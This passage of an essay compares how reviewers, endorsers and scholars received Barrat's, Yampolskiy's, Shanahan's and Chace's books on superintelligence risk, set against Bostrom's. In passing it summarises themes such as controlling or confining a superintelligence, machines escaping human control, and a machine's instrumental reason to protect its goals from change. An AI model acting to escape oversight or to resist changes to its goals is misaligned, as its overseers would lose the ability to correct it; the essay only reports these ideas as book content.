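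In the review as Routledge reprints it, however, Beidler barely mentions the purpose of most of the book. He presents it as an attempt to measure progress in AI by means of AI-completeness, the subject of the first chapter, and says that chapters 2 to 8 fill in the author's vision of superintelligence. Three of those chapters are about how to control a superintelligence. Beidler doesn't mention there that the author thinks the machines might kill everybody. The closest he comes is suggesting that readers also consult Bostrom.

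Bayesian Investor reviewed the book in August 2015, calling it "strange" and saying it had some entertainment value. He recommended it only to people who had already read other authors on the subject. Several of his complaints can be checked.

One reviewer said that Yampolskiy had not adapted his separately published papers to fit together, and that some sentences seemed identical to ones in earlier chapters. The table of contents supports the first criticism. Nine of the ten chapters have their own conclusions section, AI-completeness gets a chapter and then a section in another chapter, and the last chapter returns to the case against machine ethics made in the seventh. Beidler disagreed and credited the ninth chapter, on what Yampolskiy calls efficiency theory, with "unifying the book". Its headings cover information, computation, time, space and randomness. These topics could plausibly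 connect the chapters on AI-completeness and self-improvement, but nothing under the headings concerns confinement, wireheading or safety.

Yampolskiy writes that machines will try to minimise the size of their source code to run faster. Bayesian Investor thought no experienced programmer would believe this, and he was right to object. Suppose a program has to sort 10,000 names. The simplest method compares every name with every other. It needs only a few lines of code but makes about 50 million comparisons. A better method splits the list in half repeatedly, sorts the small pieces and merges them. It needs more code but makes only about 130,000 comparisons. A small program can run faster if it fits into a computer's fastest memory, but shorter code is not faster in general. Yampolskiy's convergence theory depends on the same mistake.

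Yampolskiy's book suggests that we might convince robots to worship humans as gods. Bayesian Investor asked how this would differ from Friendly AI, and whether the robots would notice contradictions in their picture of human nature. Worshippers can also be mistaken about what their god wants, and religious wars suggest that devotion would not reliably keep us safe. The book also suggests that machines might keep us for our psychokinetic powers (moving objects by thought). Yampolskiy says peer-reviewed experiments associated with the Global Consciousness Project have demonstrated such powers. That project looks for patterns in the output of random number generators during major world events, and it has not persuaded most scientists. A superintelligence could test for these powers itself, and our survival would then depend on it finding them.

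Yampolskiy's policy was to consider every idea with even a small chance of success, which explains why his book includes proposals that are hard to take seriously. But he also wanted safety to become a branch of engineering, and an engineer who lists safeguards should tell the reader which ones are not serious. Bayesian Investor found only "occasional attempts" to do this.

His remaining complaint is trivial. He mocked Yampolskiy for citing Einstein's 1905 paper in a discussion of the physical limits to intelligence, a reference that is unnecessary but harmless.

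The endorsements on Routledge's page are much warmer. Leon Reznik, a professor of computer science at the Rochester Institute of Technology, where Yampolskiy took his first degrees, called the book an "awesome textbook" for everyone from high school upwards. *CHOICE* recommended it for readers from the later years of an undergraduate degree upwards, which is more realistic because the book begins with a variation on NP-completeness. Neil Jacobstein of Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, told serious students of AI to study it. Danaylov, who had interviewed both Barrat and Chace on his podcast, compared Yampolskiy to John Connor, the hero of the *Terminator* films.

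Chace's endorsement is the most interesting because it doesn't quite match his own book. He found Yampolskiy's preference for safety engineering over ethics "refreshing", but in *Surviving AI*, published at almost the same time, he had put his own hopes in Friendly AI. The two positions are compatible if engineering is how you make sure a machine's good values last. Chace didn't mention the difference, though, and may not have thought hard about it.

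### Shanahan: clear, brief and fair

Reviewers agreed more about Shanahan's book than about the other three. Ricardo Laskaris, a librarian at York University in Toronto, reviewed *The Technological Singularity* for Library Journal in September 2015 and called it an "evenhanded primer". He liked its contrast between copying a brain and designing a mind from scratch, and noted that Shanahan uses precise argument rather than jargon. He ranked the book's ideas with those of better-known popular scientists such as Richard Dawkins, and was pleased that it had none of the scorn for people who reject science. Imperial College London quoted his verdict when it announced the book, and the publisher quotes it too. Penguin Random House also quotes *Engineering & Technology* magazine, which found the book "succinct, comprehensive and commendably accessible".

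Perkowitz, who had no evident tie to Shanahan, reviewed Shanahan's book for the Los Angeles Review of Books in February 2016. He also praised its clear explanations, and took from it that AI was unlikely to turn monstrous but that the stakes were too high to ignore the possibility. He read it alongside *Machines of Loving Grace*, by the New York Times journalist John Markoff, which distinguishes machines that replace people from machines that extend what people can do. Perkowitz thought the second kind made machines less likely to come to dominate, and concluded that there was "no need to panic quite yet".

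Markoff's distinction identifies a choice that Shanahan's two routes leave out, since both end with a machine that could do a person's job. But that choice protects people less than it seems to. Perkowitz reports that Markoff saw that technologies that extend people's abilities can also displace them. A programmer's assistant that keeps improving may eventually work without a programmer.

John Wyatt, a doctor and Christian writer on ethics, reviewed Shanahan's book in 2020. He noted, but did not dispute, its entirely naturalistic view of the mind, and he called its assessment thoughtful and well informed. His one reservation was that it moves between realistic forecasts and something closer to "science fantasy", such as the worker who never eats or sleeps. That passage now looks like one of the more realistic in the book, since companies rent out software that works all night.

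The philosopher Paula Boddington gave the fullest explanation of why Shanahan's book is useful. In *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence Books* (2017), Nigel Warburton asked her to recommend five titles. She was tired of hearing some people say that robots would enslave us by 2035 and others say that there was nothing to worry about, when ordinary readers could not tell who was right. She thought Shanahan helped such readers follow the dispute by showing step by step what it would take to reproduce a mouse's brain.

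Boddington also valued the book's philosophy. Derek Parfit and Bernard Williams had invented cases in which one person's mind splits into two, to test what makes someone the same person over time. She credited Shanahan with showing that AI could make those cases real, once someone could copy a mind on a computer.

Paula Boddington updated her list in 2023, keeping three of the original five titles, including Shanahan's, and adding three new ones, according to Five Books' *Books by Paula Boddington*. She dropped John Havens's *Heartificial Intelligence* and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, both published a year after Shanahan's book. Shanahan's place on the new list is better evidence of lasting value than a good review in the month of publication, because the update came during the excitement over ChatGPT, when a book about mouse brains might easily have looked out of date. Boddington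 and Shanahan are only distantly connected through the Future of Life Institute, which gave money to her research and whose open letter he had signed.

Nadine Miller translated the book into German for the Berlin publisher Matthes & Seitz as *Die technologische Singularität* (2021). The German edition's description on Goodreads is more alarming than the American publisher's. It defines the singularity as the moment when machines can improve themselves so far that they escape human control. The American description says that machines or enhanced biological minds could overtake people, and asks whether the result would be apocalypse or utopia.

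Lucas Curstädt (2022) reviewed the translation in *MEDIENwissenschaft*, a German media studies journal, under the title *Murray Shanahan*. The three-page review's subject headings include surveillance technologies and tech companies. Neither is among Shanahan's main concerns, which suggests that by 2022 a media scholar came to a book about AI with different questions from those people asked in 2015.

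### Chace: a guide to other people's books

Nearly all the published praise for *Surviving AI* came from endorsements and reader reviews. The endorsers had some standing. They included Tallinn and Danaher, an academic who wrote about the subject. But an author or publisher chooses which endorsements to print, so endorsements can't show how many readers disliked the book.

Chace got more attention as a guide to what others had written. Five Books lists him as a novelist and draws on his recommendations for its pages about AI, which include his explanation of Bostrom's example of a machine that is told to make paperclips and might use humans as material. He explains other people's ideas very well.

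Chace's own review of *Superintelligence* shows how much he owed to it. He thought Bostrom "surely right" on the main point, that superintelligence deserves serious attention. But he questioned why a superintelligence would obey for ever the instructions people gave it at the start, when it might live for aeons and discover things about physics and consciousness that we can't guess at. He added that Bostrom was a good deal smarter than he was, and that he hoped Bostrom was right.

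Bostrom could answer that a machine has an instrumental reason to protect its goals. That argument addresses deliberate changes better than it addresses gradual drift or a goal that turns out to make no sense once the machine understands the world. Chace's doubt was therefore worth developing, and it may help explain why he later put more hope in a superintelligence that accepts us of its own accord.

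### What scholars made of the books

Few academic journals reviewed any of the four books. Berke's essay covers Barrat along with two other authors, Curstädt's three-page review appeared seven years after Shanahan's first edition, and *CHOICE* is a buying guide for libraries.

Brundage's review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *Futures* contains the clearest academic judgment of where Barrat's book fits in the literature. Brundage divides earlier work on long-term risks from AI into conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and "journalistic books", and names Barrat's as an example of the last. He judges *Superintelligence* "markedly more up-to-date, clear, rigorous, and comprehensive" than all of this earlier work.

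The journal accepted Brundage's review on 18 July 2015 and put it online on 8 August, the day after Shanahan's book came out and before Chace launched his. Brundage's verdict therefore places Bostrom above Barrat and papers like Omohundro's, but does not cover the other three books. The review also came from the same small community as the books. Brundage thanks Baum, who had reviewed Barrat, and Grace, whose criticism of Bostrom he quotes.

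He was right that Bostrom is more rigorous. Barrat gives no reason for the 3% figure behind his opening story, while Bostrom breaks the speed of an intelligence explosion into two factors, effort and difficulty, so that a critic such as Grace can look for evidence about each. His claim about clarity is more debatable. Baum, who knew the subject well, found Barrat's interviews useful to experts and his prose plain enough for newcomers, and few people would call Bostrom's prose that plain.

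Scholars debating superintelligence usually responded to Bostrom. Goertzel knew Barrat's work and had helped him run a survey, but when he set out his objections to the case for alarm in November 2015, he addressed them to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. None of the four books drew a scholarly reply on the scale of his 33-page article.

A University of Oxford page about its AI ethics research repeats Boddington's recommendation of Shanahan's book as a good introduction to the singularity. A Roanoke College course page quotes from Barrat's book, which also has an Italian edition, *La nostra invenzione finale*. These isolated examples can't establish how widely the books were taught or translated, but they suggest that people turn to Barrat for the history and interviews and to Shanahan for a first explanation.

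Citation counts would be a poor way to rank the four books. Most of Yampolskiy's chapters had already appeared as papers, so a researcher who used his ideas on AI-completeness or machine ethics could cite a paper instead, and the book's count would then understate his influence. Barrat's count could overstate his influence, because a passing mention, such as Brundage's citation of him as an example of a type, counts as much as a citation from someone who had built on his work.

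### Why Bostrom's book overshadowed the others

Bostrom's book shares some advantages with each of the four, which helps in judging the usual explanations.

| Book | Published | Publisher | Author | Kind of book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrat | October 2013 | Thomas Dunne, a trade imprint | Film-maker | Journalism |
| Bostrom | 2014 | Oxford University Press | Oxford philosopher | Long original argument |
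| Shanahan | August 2015 | MIT Press | Professor of robotics | Short primer |
| Yampolskiy | 2015 | CRC Press | Computer scientist | Collected papers |
| Chace | September 2015 | His own company | Former businessman | Survey for newcomers |

Timing clearly played a part. Shanahan told Imperial that he had begun his book before interest in AI surged. By the time he finished, Musk and Gates had already recommended Bostrom's book, and a reader who wanted one book on the subject had probably bought it. Barrat published too early, when human-level AI was, as Baum remarked, "essentially never in the news". But he was less than a year ahead of Bostrom, and the news that made AI risk famous came in the winter of 2014 to 2015, when both books were on sale and reporters could have recommended either.

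The publisher matters most in explaining the reception of Chace's book. Newspapers and library journals seldom review self-published books, so *Surviving AI* had little chance of independent notice, however good it was. The publisher can't explain the reception of Shanahan's book, because MIT Press is about as respectable as Oxford University Press.

**The author's standing** is another possible explanation. After *Reason* reviewed *Superintelligence*, somebody posted the review for discussion under the title *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* and marvelled at how much awareness "one high-status academic" could raise with a book. Barrat, a documentary-maker, could not have done the same, and his heavy use of quotations from experts suggests that he knew it. But Shanahan was also a professor at a famous university and, unlike Bostrom, had spent his career building AI systems.

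The remaining factors are **genre and originality**, which are hard to separate. Shanahan had an academic press and a professorship, but unlike Bostrom he did not make a long argument of his own that other scholars had to answer. When a primer explains a debate fairly, its readers go on to cite the people whose ideas it explains. The same is true of Chace's survey and Barrat's reporting, both of which openly credit their main ideas to others. Yampolskiy did offer new definitions and proofs, but he had already published them separately, and his book also covers psychokinesis.

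Originality probably explains more of the gap among scholars than among the public. Few people who bought *Superintelligence* because Gates recommended it are likely to have compared its arguments with Barrat's. Fame also widened the gap. Once Bostrom's book became the standard citation, newcomers had to cite it to join the discussion, so a modest advantage could become a very large one without any further difference in quality. Five books are too few to show how much each cause contributed.

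Public demand has also continued to follow the news. Barrat's publisher reissued *Our Final Invention* in 2023 with what Quercus calls an "urgent new preface", a few months after ChatGPT had prompted millions of people to wonder about the subject. The blurbs still include the ten-year-old sentence from Kirkus Reviews about enthusiasts outnumbering the worried.
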